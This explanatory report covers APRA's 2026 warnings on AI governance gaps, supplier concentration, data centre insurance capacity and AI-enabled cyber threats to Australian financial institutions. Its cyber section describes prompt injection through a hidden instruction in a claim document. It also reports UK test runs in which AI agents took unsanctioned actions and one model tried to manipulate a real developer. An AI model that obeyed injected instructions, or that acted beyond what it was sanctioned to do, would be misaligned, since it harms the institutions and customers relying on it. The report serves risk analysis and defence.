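# APRA's November 2026 warnings on AI risk and data centre insurance

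## What APRA said in November 2026 and how it came to say it

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the financial safety of Australia's banks, insurers and most of its retirement funds. In November 2026 it gave two warnings related to artificial intelligence (AI). In one, its chair, John Lonsdale, said that, "to be blunt", two of APRA's three concerns about AI had escalated. Wood (2026) reported the remark on 12 November in *Regulator says AI threat has worsened and governance still lags*, an article in the trade publication Insurance Business. AI governance here means the policies, responsibilities, records and checks through which an institution decides how to use AI and notices problems.

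APRA gave the other warning on the same day, in a new edition of its System Risk Outlook, a twice-yearly report on risks to the Australian financial system. According to Wood (2026), in *Data centre insurance capacity stretched as regulator warns on AI*, APRA judged that the scale of investment in data centres was stretching insurance capacity. Insurance capacity is the most cover that insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) are together able and willing to provide for a given risk.

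Lonsdale warned about risks that AI poses to the institutions APRA supervises. The insurance warning is about the buildings and equipment the AI industry runs on, and it would apply even if no Australian bank used AI.

It is not clear which two concerns Lonsdale meant or where he was speaking. Wood's headline refers to a worsened threat and lagging governance, and the article's keywords include AI cyber threat and third-party risk, the risk that comes with relying on outside companies. Together these may suggest a list of cyber threat, suppliers and governance, with the first two getting worse, but that list is unconfirmed and does not appear in APRA's earlier documents. The letter on AI that APRA (2026) sent to industry in April has four headings: information security, governance, suppliers, and assurance, which means the testing and auditing of AI systems. In the Outlook of May 2026, APRA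 (2026) listed five key concerns. Therese McCarthy Hockey, one of the members who run the regulator, named three risks in a June speech that APRA published, but all three involve dependence on suppliers. It is therefore safe to conclude only that APRA's chair thought most of the regulator's concerns about AI had grown.

AI was only part of the November Outlook. Owens (2026), in *Seven weeks to a quantum deadline*, also highlighted strain in private credit (non-bank lending outside public markets) after a developer collapsed, crisis planning that assumes things will go wrong, and an overhaul of encryption with a milestone at the end of the year. That timing matches advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, that organisations should have a plan by the end of 2026 for moving to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. McCarthy Hockey had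 passed on this advice in June.

*APRA warns banks against letting mortgage rivalry erode standards* (Tchetchenian, 2026) reported that APRA was keeping its limit on lending to heavily indebted borrowers. No more than 20 per cent of a bank's new mortgages may go to people who owe six times their income or more. APRA found that riskier lending was contained, but it was watching whether competition for borrowers was weakening lending standards. *APRA warns AI and technology dependencies are reshaping financial system risks* (Recamara, 2026) reported that APRA was widening its attention to technology and that 80 of the top 100 service providers were located offshore.

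### What a prudential regulator does

A prudential regulator tries to make sure that financial institutions can repay depositors and pay policyholders' valid claims, even in a recession. APRA sets standards for institutions and checks whether they meet them. The best-known standards concern capital, which absorbs losses, and liquidity, the ability to meet demands for cash as they fall due. But a bank with ample capital can still fail its customers if its payment systems stop working or an intruder corrupts its records. APRA therefore also supervises how institutions manage their operations, information security and outside suppliers, and it deals with AI mainly as part of this work.

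In the May Outlook, APRA argued against a zero-failure regime, which it said would restrict risk-taking so severely that the financial system could not do its job in the economy. Its attitude to AI is similar. In the April letter, APRA told institutions that failing to embrace AI might put them at a strategic disadvantage, and in June McCarthy Hockey went further, saying that not exploring the technology could be an existential risk for them. APRA therefore issued the November warnings as an agency that wants banks and insurers to use AI but is unhappy with how well they control it.

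APRA supervises banking (including mutuals), general and life insurance, reinsurance, private health insurance, friendly societies and most of superannuation. Institutions in these industries hold around A$9.8 trillion in assets. Superannuation is Australia's retirement savings system, in which employers must pay a share of each worker's earnings into a fund and a trustee invests the money until the worker retires. The funds have grown large enough to matter to banks as well. By APRA's figures, they provide just over 10 per cent of banks' domestic funding and hold around 30 per cent of both banks' short-term debt and their equity. If the funds had to sell those holdings quickly, banks' funding would become more expensive. Links like these are the reason for a report on the whole system, in addition to the supervision of each institution.

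Consumer protection is mostly the job of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, financial markets and the way financial firms treat their customers. Lonsdale (2026), in *Opening Statement to Senate Economics Legislation Committee*, said the collapse of two investment schemes, First Guardian and Shield, had a devastating impact on thousands of people, and set out each agency's responsibilities. ASIC regulates the schemes, while APRA supervises the superannuation trustees, who must examine an investment option before offering it to members and monitor it afterwards.

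If the same division applied to AI, ASIC would examine whether an insurer's automated claims handling treats customers fairly, and APRA would examine whether the insurer can control the system and keep operating without it. The two regulators' roles overlap on cyber security, and they worked on it together during 2026.

### How the warnings built up

APRA published its first System Risk Outlook on 20 November 2025. APRA (2025) presented it as a way to understand how shocks could flow through the financial system and how connections between industries could amplify them. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA issues new report on financial system risks* (2025), APRA considered the system safe, stable and resilient. Late in 2025, APRA also reviewed the use of AI at 11 banks, insurers and superannuation trustees, and found that they were adopting it faster than they were learning to govern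 it.

In early April 2026, before APRA had published those findings, the American AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said had surpassed "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. APRA wrote to industry on 30 April. It reported the results of the review, which predated Mythos, and urged institutions to strengthen their cyber defences because the threat had since changed. In its release on the letter, APRA said that it expected models of this kind to raise the probability, speed and scale of cyber attacks. It also warned in the letter that it might take enforcement action against institutions that failed to manage AI risks adequately. ASIC also called for stronger cyber resilience on 8 May.

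The May Outlook came out on the 21st. In the accompanying release, APRA (2026) quoted Lonsdale as saying that developments in AI were "outpacing the ability of many entities to manage the risks". He began his 5 June statement to the Senate committee by assuring senators that the system remained strong and stable, then made the same point about AI.

Later that month the emphasis moved towards suppliers. APRA's event notice, *AFIA Risk Summit* (2026), dates McCarthy Hockey's Melbourne speech to 24 June. Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened its most advanced model to selected organisations outside the United States, including some in Australia, and within days the US government had ordered the company to suspend foreign access. McCarthy Hockey concluded from this that frontier AI (the most capable models available at a given time) carries a "sovereign access risk", meaning that a foreign government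 can cut off a technology on which an Australian institution depends. The April letter had discussed reliance on single providers at length but had not mentioned this risk.

By then, APRA and ASIC were holding roundtables with the industry. ASIC counted nine in June and July, held with support from the Australian Signals Directorate and attended by more than 600 people. Over 380 organisations took part, from large banks to mortgage brokers and technology suppliers, according to *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), the two regulators' August summary of the discussions. The participants' main message was that the industry understood the danger and now had to act on it. This is useful evidence of opinion across a wide range of firms, but weaker evidence of how prepared they were, because firms chose what to tell the regulators and each other.

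APRA's Corporate Plan was the last step before November. *APRA sharpens insurer scrutiny on AI, cyber and climate risk* (Cueto, 2026) reported on 21 August that APRA would require work on AI governance and preparedness for quantum computing, and reviews under CPS 230, its operational risk standard. APRA also undertook to keep the overall regulatory burden broadly flat by cutting duplicate reporting elsewhere.

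On 21 November, days after the warnings, Bolivar (2026) reported in *APRA calls Microsoft outage a "near miss" for financial system* that APRA's deputy chair had said almost 50 of the financial system's top offshore suppliers were in the United States.

### What changed between May and November

Between the two rounds of statements, APRA strengthened its warning on some points, left it unchanged on one and added a new subject.

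| Subject | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threat | More sophisticated, partly through the use of highly advanced AI models | An AI threat that "has worsened", in Wood's headline |
| AI governance | Less mature than the pace of adoption requires | Still lagging |
| Suppliers | Many institutions relying on the same providers, AI providers among them | 80 of the top 100 service providers offshore, in Recamara's report |
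| Insurance | Well-capitalised insurers with supportive reinsurance | Data centre investment stretching capacity, in Wood's report |
| Next stress test | Five largest banks, with a global energy shock at the centre | AI-driven disruption, for the first time, in 2027 |

APRA's language on cyber risk had been getting stronger for months. In April it wrote of "the potential for increased cyber threats" from frontier models, and in May it still described the threat as potential. By June McCarthy Hockey was calling frontier AI a paradigm shift, and in August APRA and ASIC described it as "a real and present risk" to the financial system. Lonsdale's use of "escalated" continues that pattern. McCarthy Hockey said in June that APRA held its view "on the good authority of our security agency peers", so the stronger wording may owe as much to what those agencies told APRA as to anything its supervisors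 saw inside banks. It is sensible for a financial regulator to rely on security agencies for this, but it means that APRA's statements and theirs are not independent evidence of the same trend.

APRA's wording on governance hardly changed. It wrote in April that governance had not matured at the same pace as AI adoption, repeated the point in May, and said in November that governance was still lagging. Institutions may have made progress over that time, since a bank that improves its controls every month will still fall behind if it deploys AI faster than that. Only evidence from inside the institutions can show whether they did.

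APRA's warning about suppliers became more precise between May and November. In May it warned that reliance on common providers could leave the system with a single point of failure, and observed that a larger share of institutions relied on providers based in the United States than on providers in the Middle East, where a war was then disrupting energy supply. The November figure of 80 in 100 quantifies the dependence, but it covers service providers of all kinds, so it does not measure dependence on AI companies in particular.

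The insurance warning is compatible with APRA's findings in May, when it found insurers' capital comfortably above the regulatory minimum and thought that their reinsurance helped them to go on providing cover. The summary of the May edition did not mention data centres. The May findings were about solvency, which is an insurer's ability to pay claims on policies it has already sold, whereas the warning is about capacity, which is how much new cover the market will sell to one very large and expensive site. A solvent insurer can decline such business, and doing so may help it stay solvent.

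APRA maintained throughout that the Australian system is resilient, as it had said in its first Outlook and again in May. There is good evidence that banks are financially resilient. Across 2024 and 2025, APRA stress-tested banks against a hypothetical downturn in which unemployment reached 10 per cent, house prices fell by 40 per cent, funding costs rose and a cyber incident hit a critical service provider. The participating banks took large losses but stayed above their regulatory minimums for capital and liquidity and kept lending.

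Such a result applies only partly to the risks Lonsdale described. Capital can pay for the damage from an attack, but it cannot restore a payment system or replace an AI model that a foreign government has withdrawn. The cyber incident in those tests was also one part of a scenario centred on a recession. APRA will first model AI-driven disruption in 2027, so its assurances of resilience up to November 2026 were not based on such a test.

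## What it means that governance lags, and how APRA knows

Governance lags when an institution's use of AI grows faster than its ability to oversee it. According to RegTech Analyst's *APRA calls for better AI risk management in finance* (2026), APRA expects institutions to narrow the gap between the power of the technology they use and "their ability to monitor and control it". An insurer can run an AI model that performs well and still be unable to tell its supervisor who is responsible for it, where else in the business staff use it, or when anyone last tested it. APRA's complaint about governance is mostly that institutions lack this kind of information.

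### The parts of AI governance

After a storm damages thousands of homes, for example, an insurer can use a triage model to sort the claims it can pay at once from those that need a visit from an assessor. In its April letter, APRA named claims triage among the AI uses that institutions were trialling or introducing, and set out the minimum it expects of them.

The board has to understand the technology well enough to question what managers and suppliers tell it, and to decide how much error the insurer will tolerate. Institutions record such limits in a risk appetite statement. APRA also wants boards to define triggers, which are levels of poor performance at which someone must act. For example, a board might decide that staff will go back to sorting claims by hand if the model sends more than 6% of them to the wrong queue.

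Each model needs a named owner, from design to retirement, and an entry in an inventory of AI tools and uses, because nobody can test a model that nobody has listed. Choosing the owner is difficult because the technology team typically buys and installs the model, while the claims department knows how a wrong decision affects a customer. *AI Risk Management in the Financial Services Sector* (2026), a guide by the Actuaries Institute and the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute, recommends that whoever deploys a model should not be the sole judge of its risk.

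For high-risk decisions, such as refusing a claim, APRA expects a person to take part and someone to be accountable. Superannuation trustees face a stricter limit, because they must exercise certain discretions personally and so cannot hand them to a model, according to Rockman, McQuillen and colleagues (2026) in *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management*, an article for the law firm MinterEllison. To check that human review has not become a formality, the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute advise organisations to count how often reviewers overrule the model, since a review that never changes anything is almost certainly not working.

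Once the model is in use, someone has to keep comparing its decisions with the right answers and retest it whenever the supplier changes it. Finally, people who neither built nor bought the model need to check that all of this happens. Many financial institutions divide the work into "three lines of defence". In the triage case, the claims and technology departments would manage the model's day-to-day risks, risk and compliance staff would challenge their decisions, and internal auditors would test whether the controls work.

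### A gap is different from a fault or a loss

Suppose the triage model sorts 96 of every 100 claims correctly, more than the staff did before, but nobody has checked it since its launch. The insurer has a governance gap, even though the model has no serious fault and no customer has lost money because of it.

Without monitoring, an insurer knows only how its model performed at launch. If accuracy fell to 85 in 100 next month, the insurer would have no routine way of finding out, and might first hear of it from angry customers or the people who handle their complaints. This gap exists even while the model is working well. An executive could reasonably object that customers care about accuracy and that monitoring costs money, but the launch results don't show whether the model is still accurate.

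Conversely, an insurer with excellent controls may launch a poor model, discover the problem within a fortnight and withdraw it. The insurer may have lost a little money, but its governance worked. A bad model may also run for months without causing a loss if assessors happen to correct its mistakes.

Nearly everything APRA has published about AI governance describes gaps. These gaps are evidence that institutions might fail to notice a problem, but only indirect evidence that their models are making bad decisions.

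### What APRA found in late 2025

APRA's main evidence is its late 2025 review. In the letter it described the participants as "selected large" banks, insurers and superannuation trustees. In her June speech, which APRA published, McCarthy Hockey called them "11 representative entities". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because large institutions can afford more specialists than small ones and may also use more AI, so their problems need not resemble those of a small mutual bank or a niche insurer. APRA wrote that the lessons would help institutions at an earlier stage of adoption. A sample of large firms suits that purpose, but it cannot show what share of all regulated institutions has a given weakness.

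All 11 institutions were using AI. Their boards took a strong interest in its benefits, particularly for productivity, efficiency and customer experience, but many directors were still acquiring the technical knowledge they needed to challenge management. APRA thought that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at unpredictable model behaviour or at how a failure would affect critical operations. A vendor knows its product, but it wants to sell it and has seldom tested it on the insurer's own claims. Rockman and colleagues similarly warn an institution's own staff against giving boards commercially optimistic accounts of AI that leave out the risks.

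Most of the institutions recognised that APRA's existing standards apply to AI, but few had put working arrangements in place to apply them. APRA observed a tendency to treat AI as "just another technology". Most of the weaknesses it listed arise after launch, with institutions doing too little to monitor models in use, manage changes to them and retire them properly. One plausible reason is that a model needs formal approval to launch, but no similar step forces anyone to review it once it is in use.

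APRA also found staff using AI tools outside approved controls. It commended institutions for encouraging employees to experiment, but many relied on written policy or on detecting misuse afterwards, and lacked technical restrictions to prevent it. If a claims handler breaks policy by pasting a customer's medical report into an unapproved chatbot, the company may find out from a log the following week, but by then the report has left the company. Restrictions can backfire, however. The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute describe an organisation that picks a weak AI tool because it seems safe, and whose staff then use other tools without oversight.

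APRA found that institutions relied on one-off checks and sampling for assurance. Few had continuous monitoring that would promptly catch declining accuracy, bias or a broken control. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills and tools to examine AI, especially AI agents (systems that take actions on their own), automated decisions and code written with AI's help. APRA also found weaknesses in information security and supplier management.

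The letter gives no counts, so it is hard to know how much weight to give these findings. In a group of 11, "few" might mean one institution or three, and "many" might mean five or nine. APRA also gave no error rates and described no case of an unmonitored model harming a customer. It may have had good reason to be vague, since precise figures on so small a group could help outsiders guess which bank had which problem. In the review's favour, APRA's own supervisors drew the conclusions rather than leaving institutions to rate themselves.

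### Why a yearly check can miss a failing model

APRA says point-in-time checks are ill suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". A model can become less accurate without learning anything new. The claims an insurer receives may change, as when a new kind of flood damage appears, or the supplier may update the model without giving the insurer a chance to test the new version. Specialists call a gradual loss of accuracy "drift".

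In an example with invented numbers, the triage model sorts 10,000 claims a month. In January, auditors check 400 of them and find 16 in the wrong queue. That is an error rate of 4 per cent, within the board's limit of 6 per cent. The rate stays there until March and then rises by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Actual error rate | Claims in the wrong queue that month | Rate found at the last yearly check | Errors to expect in a monthly sample of 400 |
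|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4% | 400 | 4% | 16 |
| April | 5% | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| June | 7% | 700 | 4% | 28 |
| September | 10% | 1,000 | 4% | 40 |
| December | 13% | 1,300 | 4% | 52 |

The model exceeds the board's limit in June, but the file shows 4 per cent until the following January. Over the year, the model sends 9,300 claims to the wrong queue, compared with 4,800 if the rate had held steady.

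Auditors who checked 400 claims every month would probably catch the problem by the middle of the year. Samples vary by chance, so the auditors need an alarm level that a model working properly would seldom reach. At a true error rate of 4 per cent, a sample of 400 contains 26 or more errors only about one month in a hundred. An alarm set at 26 would more likely than not go off in June, and the chance of at least one alarm between April and July is above 95 per cent.

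This requires twelve times as much checking. The insurer can't avoid the extra work by spreading the original 400 claims over the year, because that leaves about 33 a month, and in a sample that small, even a doubling of the error rate from 4 to 8 per cent adds only one or two errors. The next yearly check may also understate the problem. If the auditors sample evenly from the previous twelve months, they will find an error rate of just under 8 per cent when the model's current rate is already 13 per cent.

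Monthly sampling works here because an assessor can soon establish which queue a claim belonged in. A lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower will default, so in the meantime its staff have to watch for indirect signs, such as a change in who applies or in how often employees overrule the model. Continuous monitoring is therefore difficult in practice, and for some models it will give only a rough warning.

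### What institutions reported about themselves

The roundtables that APRA and ASIC held in June and July reached many more firms than the review did. They dealt mainly with the cyber and operational dangers of frontier AI, so they show more about how institutions would make decisions in a crisis than about how they manage a triage model. Participants called for boards to decide certain matters in advance, including who may shut down a system and which services to restore first. They acknowledged that weaknesses in these arrangements could be as disruptive as technical ones. In the questions accompanying their summary, APRA and ASIC advise institutions to treat it as a priority gap if they would be debating such decisions for the first time during an incident.

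Firms chose what to tell their regulators, so their admissions are more informative than their assurances. Participants spoke of an urgent need for practical testing, even though a firm gains little by telling a supervisor that it has not tested its plans. APRA and ASIC did not report how many firms had not tested their plans, and the discussions could not have established the number.

The Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute do give numbers. They drew on a survey of 419 directors, executives and other decision-makers that the Human Technology Institute had commissioned in August 2025, 27 of whom worked in financial services. Of those 27, 25 said their organisation was using AI and the other two were planning to. Far fewer knew of specific controls:

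- 13 (48 per cent) said their organisation trained staff in the safe development and use of AI.
- 12 (44 per cent) said it monitored the performance of its AI systems, and the same number said it carried out risk assessments of its own uses.
- 10 (37 per cent) reported clear responsibilities for AI systems.
- 8 (30 per cent) said it listed AI risks on its risk register, the record of dangers that management tracks.
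- 6 (22 per cent) said it had a risk appetite statement for AI.

Even so, 74 per cent rated their current risk management as effective for AI. If all 27 answered that question, about 20 people were satisfied, and at least eight of them did not know of any performance monitoring. Victor Bajanov, one of the report's lead authors, thinks this should concern the sector, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI risk report warns financial services against tick-box governance*. Some of the mismatch may arise because the survey asked which controls respondents were aware of, and a director may not know that a team monitors the models every week. That gap in the director's knowledge would still be a concern.

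The survey had only 27 respondents, too few to describe an industry, and they came disproportionately from larger organisations. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share of organisations that monitor performance could plausibly be anywhere between about 28 and 63 per cent. The two institutes therefore call the results "directional intelligence". The survey is more useful as a check on APRA. Like APRA, respondents reported a lot of AI use and fairly few controls, and they answered months before APRA published its letter, so they cannot have been repeating what it said.

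### Does the lag create a risk?

APRA argues that institutions are adopting AI faster than they are developing their controls, and that this gap puts them and their customers at risk.

There is good evidence that institutions have adopted AI rapidly, although less of it measures speed than one might expect. McCarthy Hockey said that institutions had mostly been experimenting a year or two before the review, and that APRA now saw AI in decisions, dealings with customers and daily operations. She quoted the chief executive of a large bank, who had told her that the industry rushed to catch the wave and was now trying to hold on to its surfboards. Surveys mostly record how many firms use AI at one moment. *Australian lenders race to adopt AI* (Martin, 2026) reported Experian research in which 72 per cent of Australian lenders used AI in underwriting (assessing loan applications), but only 3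 per cent said their data was fully ready to support it. Experian is a vendor with a commercial interest in lenders' worries about data. "Using AI" can also mean many things. The Human Technology Institute's survey defined AI broadly enough to include any system that learns from data to make predictions, and banks had such systems long before chatbots.

The claim that controls grow more slowly than adoption is harder to establish, because it requires measurements from two dates, and APRA, the two institutes and Experian each provide them from only one. Both AI and the controls specific to it started from nothing, so if most institutions now have AI and fewer than half have the controls, adoption must have grown faster than the controls at some stage. Measurements from a single date can't show whether the gap is still widening.

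In 2024, ASIC examined how 23 financial services and credit licensees governed AI. *Beware the gap*, its report, found that not all of them were in a position to manage the challenges AI raised. APRA found much the same a year later, which suggests that the gap persisted, although the two reviews don't establish a trend because ASIC chose different firms and assessed them from a consumer protection standpoint.

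One might object that regulators always find a lag, because their job is to look for weaknesses and they rarely write to an industry to say that its controls are adequate. In October 2025, before the AI findings came out, APRA member Suzanne Smith gave a speech about technological risk. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *APRA speech a time-tested approach for a new world of technological risks* (2025), assessments against APRA's information security standard had exposed weaknesses across the sector: institutions had not fully identified and classified their information assets, and did not regularly test their incident response plans. Regulators abroad are also worried about AI. According to APRA's *System Risk Outlook* (2026), the Monetary Authority of Singapore was consulting on detailed guidance for managing AI risks.

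The objection is partly right. APRA would probably have reported some lag whatever it had found, so the headline conclusion is weak evidence on its own. Several of those who agree with APRA also gain from the conclusion, since law firms sell advice on governance and actuaries would do some of the work. The specific findings, such as whether an institution monitors its models continuously, are less vulnerable to the objection because they could have turned out otherwise. Smith's findings support the objection by showing that APRA finds lags regularly, but they also give a reason to believe this one, because an institution that has not finished listing its information assets will probably struggle to list its uses of AI.

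The drift example shows how a governance gap can lead to harm when a model goes unmonitored. Automation can add to that harm even when accuracy does not change, an effect the Actuaries Institute and UTS Human Technology Institute call volume amplification. If a team that handled 1,000 claims a month with 20 mistakes adopts AI and handles 5,000 at the same error rate, it makes 100 mistakes, and the people who used to check its work may be unable to keep up. AI agents leave less time to correct mistakes, since a defective agent can repeat the same one with every customer before anyone intervenes.

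None of this shows how often such things happen. APRA has not published any figure for institutions' losses from failing to govern AI. For one scenario, in which an attacker manipulates a bank's AI agent into making an unauthorised transfer, the two institutes estimate A$250,000 to more than A$10 million per incident, but they call the figures illustrative.

Mistakes could be common despite the lack of recorded losses, because institutions that do not monitor their models will not count the models' mistakes. But large losses eventually show up in accounts, complaints or court cases even without monitoring, so weak governance of AI had probably not cost Australian institutions very much by 2025, when many of their uses were still experiments or internal tools. That record is a poor guide to what happens once the same institutions use AI to decide on loans and claims.

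### Whether governance improved between April and November

Roundtable participants said that boards had become more engaged with the threats from frontier AI after the letter, and many attributed this to Anthropic's announcement about Mythos. Larger institutions shared what they had learned and arranged practical workshops for less advanced ones. APRA had asked for better-informed boards, so by the participants' account there was progress on one of its complaints. However, they were talking mostly about external threats, and a board can become more concerned about hackers without learning anything about its own triage model.

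There is less evidence of progress on monitoring and assurance. Rockman and colleagues wrote in May that some leading global banks had begun using AI agents to test the work of other AI agents, but they did not say that any Australian bank was doing so. This might make continuous checking affordable, though someone would still have to check the testing agents. In August, APRA and ASIC reported that defensive AI with proper governance and measurable results was still limited.

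There is no sign that institutions removed controls during these months, so the continuing lag Wood reported in November may only mean that their use of AI was still growing faster than their governance of it. It is unclear whether Lonsdale was drawing on new inspections or the 2025 findings.

APRA could settle the matter by asking the same 11 institutions the same questions again. Simple counts would be enough, such as how many keep a complete inventory of their AI and how many monitor their most important models every month. APRA could publish these counts without naming any institution, and could collect them as part of the AI governance work that Cueto reported it had announced in its August Corporate Plan.

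## How AI changes the cyber threat to financial institutions

An institution without a full list of its AI systems will find it hard to defend them. But much of the hacking risk that concerns APRA does not depend on how institutions govern AI, because criminals with good AI tools can threaten even a bank that uses no AI.

### Three different dangers

Criminals can use AI to attack any institution. They might have a model search ordinary banking software for flaws, or write a convincing email to someone in the payments team. The old defences, such as prompt software updates and strong login controls, still apply, but they have to work faster.

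Criminals can also attack the AI an institution uses. In a prompt injection, they hide instructions in material that a model will read. A claimant could attach a repair quote with a hidden instruction for the insurer's triage model to send the claim straight to payment. The attacker does not need advanced AI, and the attack works only if the insurer lets a model read claims. APRA listed prompt injection among common methods of attack in its April letter, along with data leakage, insecure connections between systems and the manipulation of AI agents.

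An AI agent can also cause an incident without an attacker, by doing something nobody asked it to do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. One of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to manipulate a real software developer. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, published online by The Record, that models from Google, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer. A bank should not expect its customer service agent to take unsanctioned actions as often as the models in AISI's tests did (about 8 per cent of runs), because AISI was testing how well the models could hack, and Mythos 5 was running without its safety filters.

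APRA is concerned about all of these dangers. In April it asked institutions to defend themselves against attackers who use AI, to protect their own AI and to control what agents can do. *Insights from the APRA-ASIC Industry Roundtables* (2026), the regulators' August summary of their discussions with industry, also warned of "unintended actions and outcomes" from increasingly autonomous systems.

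When APRA's leaders say the threat has grown, they seem to be thinking mainly of attackers. Lonsdale told reporters on 19 August that frontier AI had further heightened the cyber threat to regulated entities, according to Insurance Business' *APRA's chair just linked AI to cyber risk* (2026). Checking whether the threat has "escalated" therefore means looking mostly at what attackers can do with AI and what they have done.

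### The race to find, exploit and patch a flaw

To use a flaw in software, an attacker has to find it and develop a way to break in through it, called an exploit. To remove the flaw, the software's maker has to write a correction, called a patch, and every customer has to test and install it. If attackers find the flaw first, no patch exists, and a bank can only limit the damage, perhaps by disconnecting the affected system. If the maker finds it first, it usually announces the flaw and the patch together. Attackers can use the announcement to locate the flaw, so customers need to install the patch before attackers develop an exploit.

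If a bank takes 30 days to install a patch on all its systems and attackers need 20 days to develop an exploit, the bank is exposed for the last 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, the bank is exposed for 28 days, even though it patches as fast as before.

| Days the bank takes to patch | Days until exploitation begins | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 2 | 28 |
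| 15 | 2 | 13 |
| 12 | 2 | 10 |

Even if the bank halves its patching time, it is more exposed than it was at the start. It has to finish patching in 12 days to return to its original exposure.

The exposure also adds up across flaws. Suppose software makers announce two serious flaws a day in software the bank uses. If attackers take 20 days to build an exploit, each flaw is usable for 10 days before the bank patches it, so they will have about 20 usable flaws at any moment. If they take 2 days, each flaw is usable for 28 days and they will have 56. The example exaggerates the danger in one respect, since many flaws are never exploited.

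Incident records suggest that defenders have less and less time to respond to attacks. *AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), an article by the law firm Clyde & Co, draws on an analysis of more than 31,000 incidents by the telecommunications company Verizon. The firm concluded that the data supported this concern, but warned against thinking that AI had replaced familiar threats.

AI can also find flaws faster than an institution can fix them. If a bank's security team can fix 100 flaws a month and a new AI scanner raises the number it finds from 100 to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a month.

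| Months after the scanner arrives | Flaws waiting | Wait for a newly found flaw, if the team works in order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 1.5 months |
| 6 | 300 | 3 months |
| 12 | 600 | 6 months |

The extra flaws the scanner found were already in the bank's software. Attackers with similar tools can now find them too, so the bank can no longer count on them staying hidden.

Security teams normally manage such a queue by fixing the most serious flaws first. This works less well when attackers can chain minor flaws together. One flaw might reveal how a network is laid out, another might expose a private file, and a third might let the intruder use that file to gain wider access. In the June speech that APRA published, McCarthy Hockey said AISI's testing had confirmed that Mythos could link minor vulnerabilities into a major breach without human help. Flaws that companies would once have given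 low priority therefore "assume a new significance".

A backlog of 300 minor flaws contains 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations are useless to an attacker, and few people would have the patience to search for the exceptions, but an AI agent can try many more than a person can. Defenders need to fix only one necessary flaw to break a chain, so a bank may not need to clear its whole backlog if it can work out which flaws lead to its most important systems.

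### What APRA's review found about security

APRA's late 2025 review found several security weaknesses that would slow institutions down in this race. One was that institutions had not yet adapted their identity and access controls, which determine who can use which systems, to AI agents. Firms designed these controls for employees, who have a job title and lose their login when they leave. An agent may use several systems within a second, and may keep running after staff have forgotten the project it was for. If it has more access than it needs, an attacker who manipulates it gains that access too, and the agent's own errors can do more damage.

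APRA also found that institutions' security testing did not fully cover the AI they were introducing or attacks that use AI. Programmers using AI were producing software so quickly that they strained change and release controls. If a team doubles its code output, reviewers have twice as much to check, and any flaw they miss may later need a patch.

APRA found that institutions' patching timelines did not consistently match the faster threat. It also observed that institutions were using AI to find vulnerabilities but had difficulty fixing them as quickly, which can start a backlog like the one described above. APRA did not publish how many days institutions took to patch or how many flaws were waiting, so outsiders cannot calculate how exposed the institutions were.

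Many of these problems are older than frontier AI. Smith (2025) said in *A time-tested approach for a new world of technological risks* that APRA's earlier assessments had found inadequate authentication (the checks that users are who they claim to be) and only sporadic checks on suppliers' security. Many institutions also relied heavily on outdated systems, which often fall short of modern requirements for encryption and monitoring. In 2025, attackers targeted superannuation funds with credential stuffing, an old technique that does not need an advanced model. It involves trying passwords stolen elsewhere until some work.

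In the same speech, Smith reported that 91 per cent of institutions in APRA's latest stakeholder survey rated cyber security a critical or high risk. They were worried well before Mythos, yet the weaknesses persisted. This history makes APRA's warning more credible, because faster attacks do the most harm where basic controls are poor. It also means some of what is now called AI risk is a long-standing failure to maintain those controls.

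### How capable the models are

AISI provides the best public evidence of what the models can do. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which it published in April 2026, describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, succeeded in 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

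The other kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete many steps in order. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of a range called The Last Ones. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model averaged 16.

AISI then tested a newer version of the same model, which did better. AISI also built harder ranges, and on 1 December its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

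| Results published | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
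| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

In samples of 10, a rise from three successes to six could be luck, but the December result is much harder to explain as luck. Zero Energy also has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI had not deliberately built a way in.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, estimated the length of task that models could complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would make the length almost six times as great after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed better than both trends predicted.

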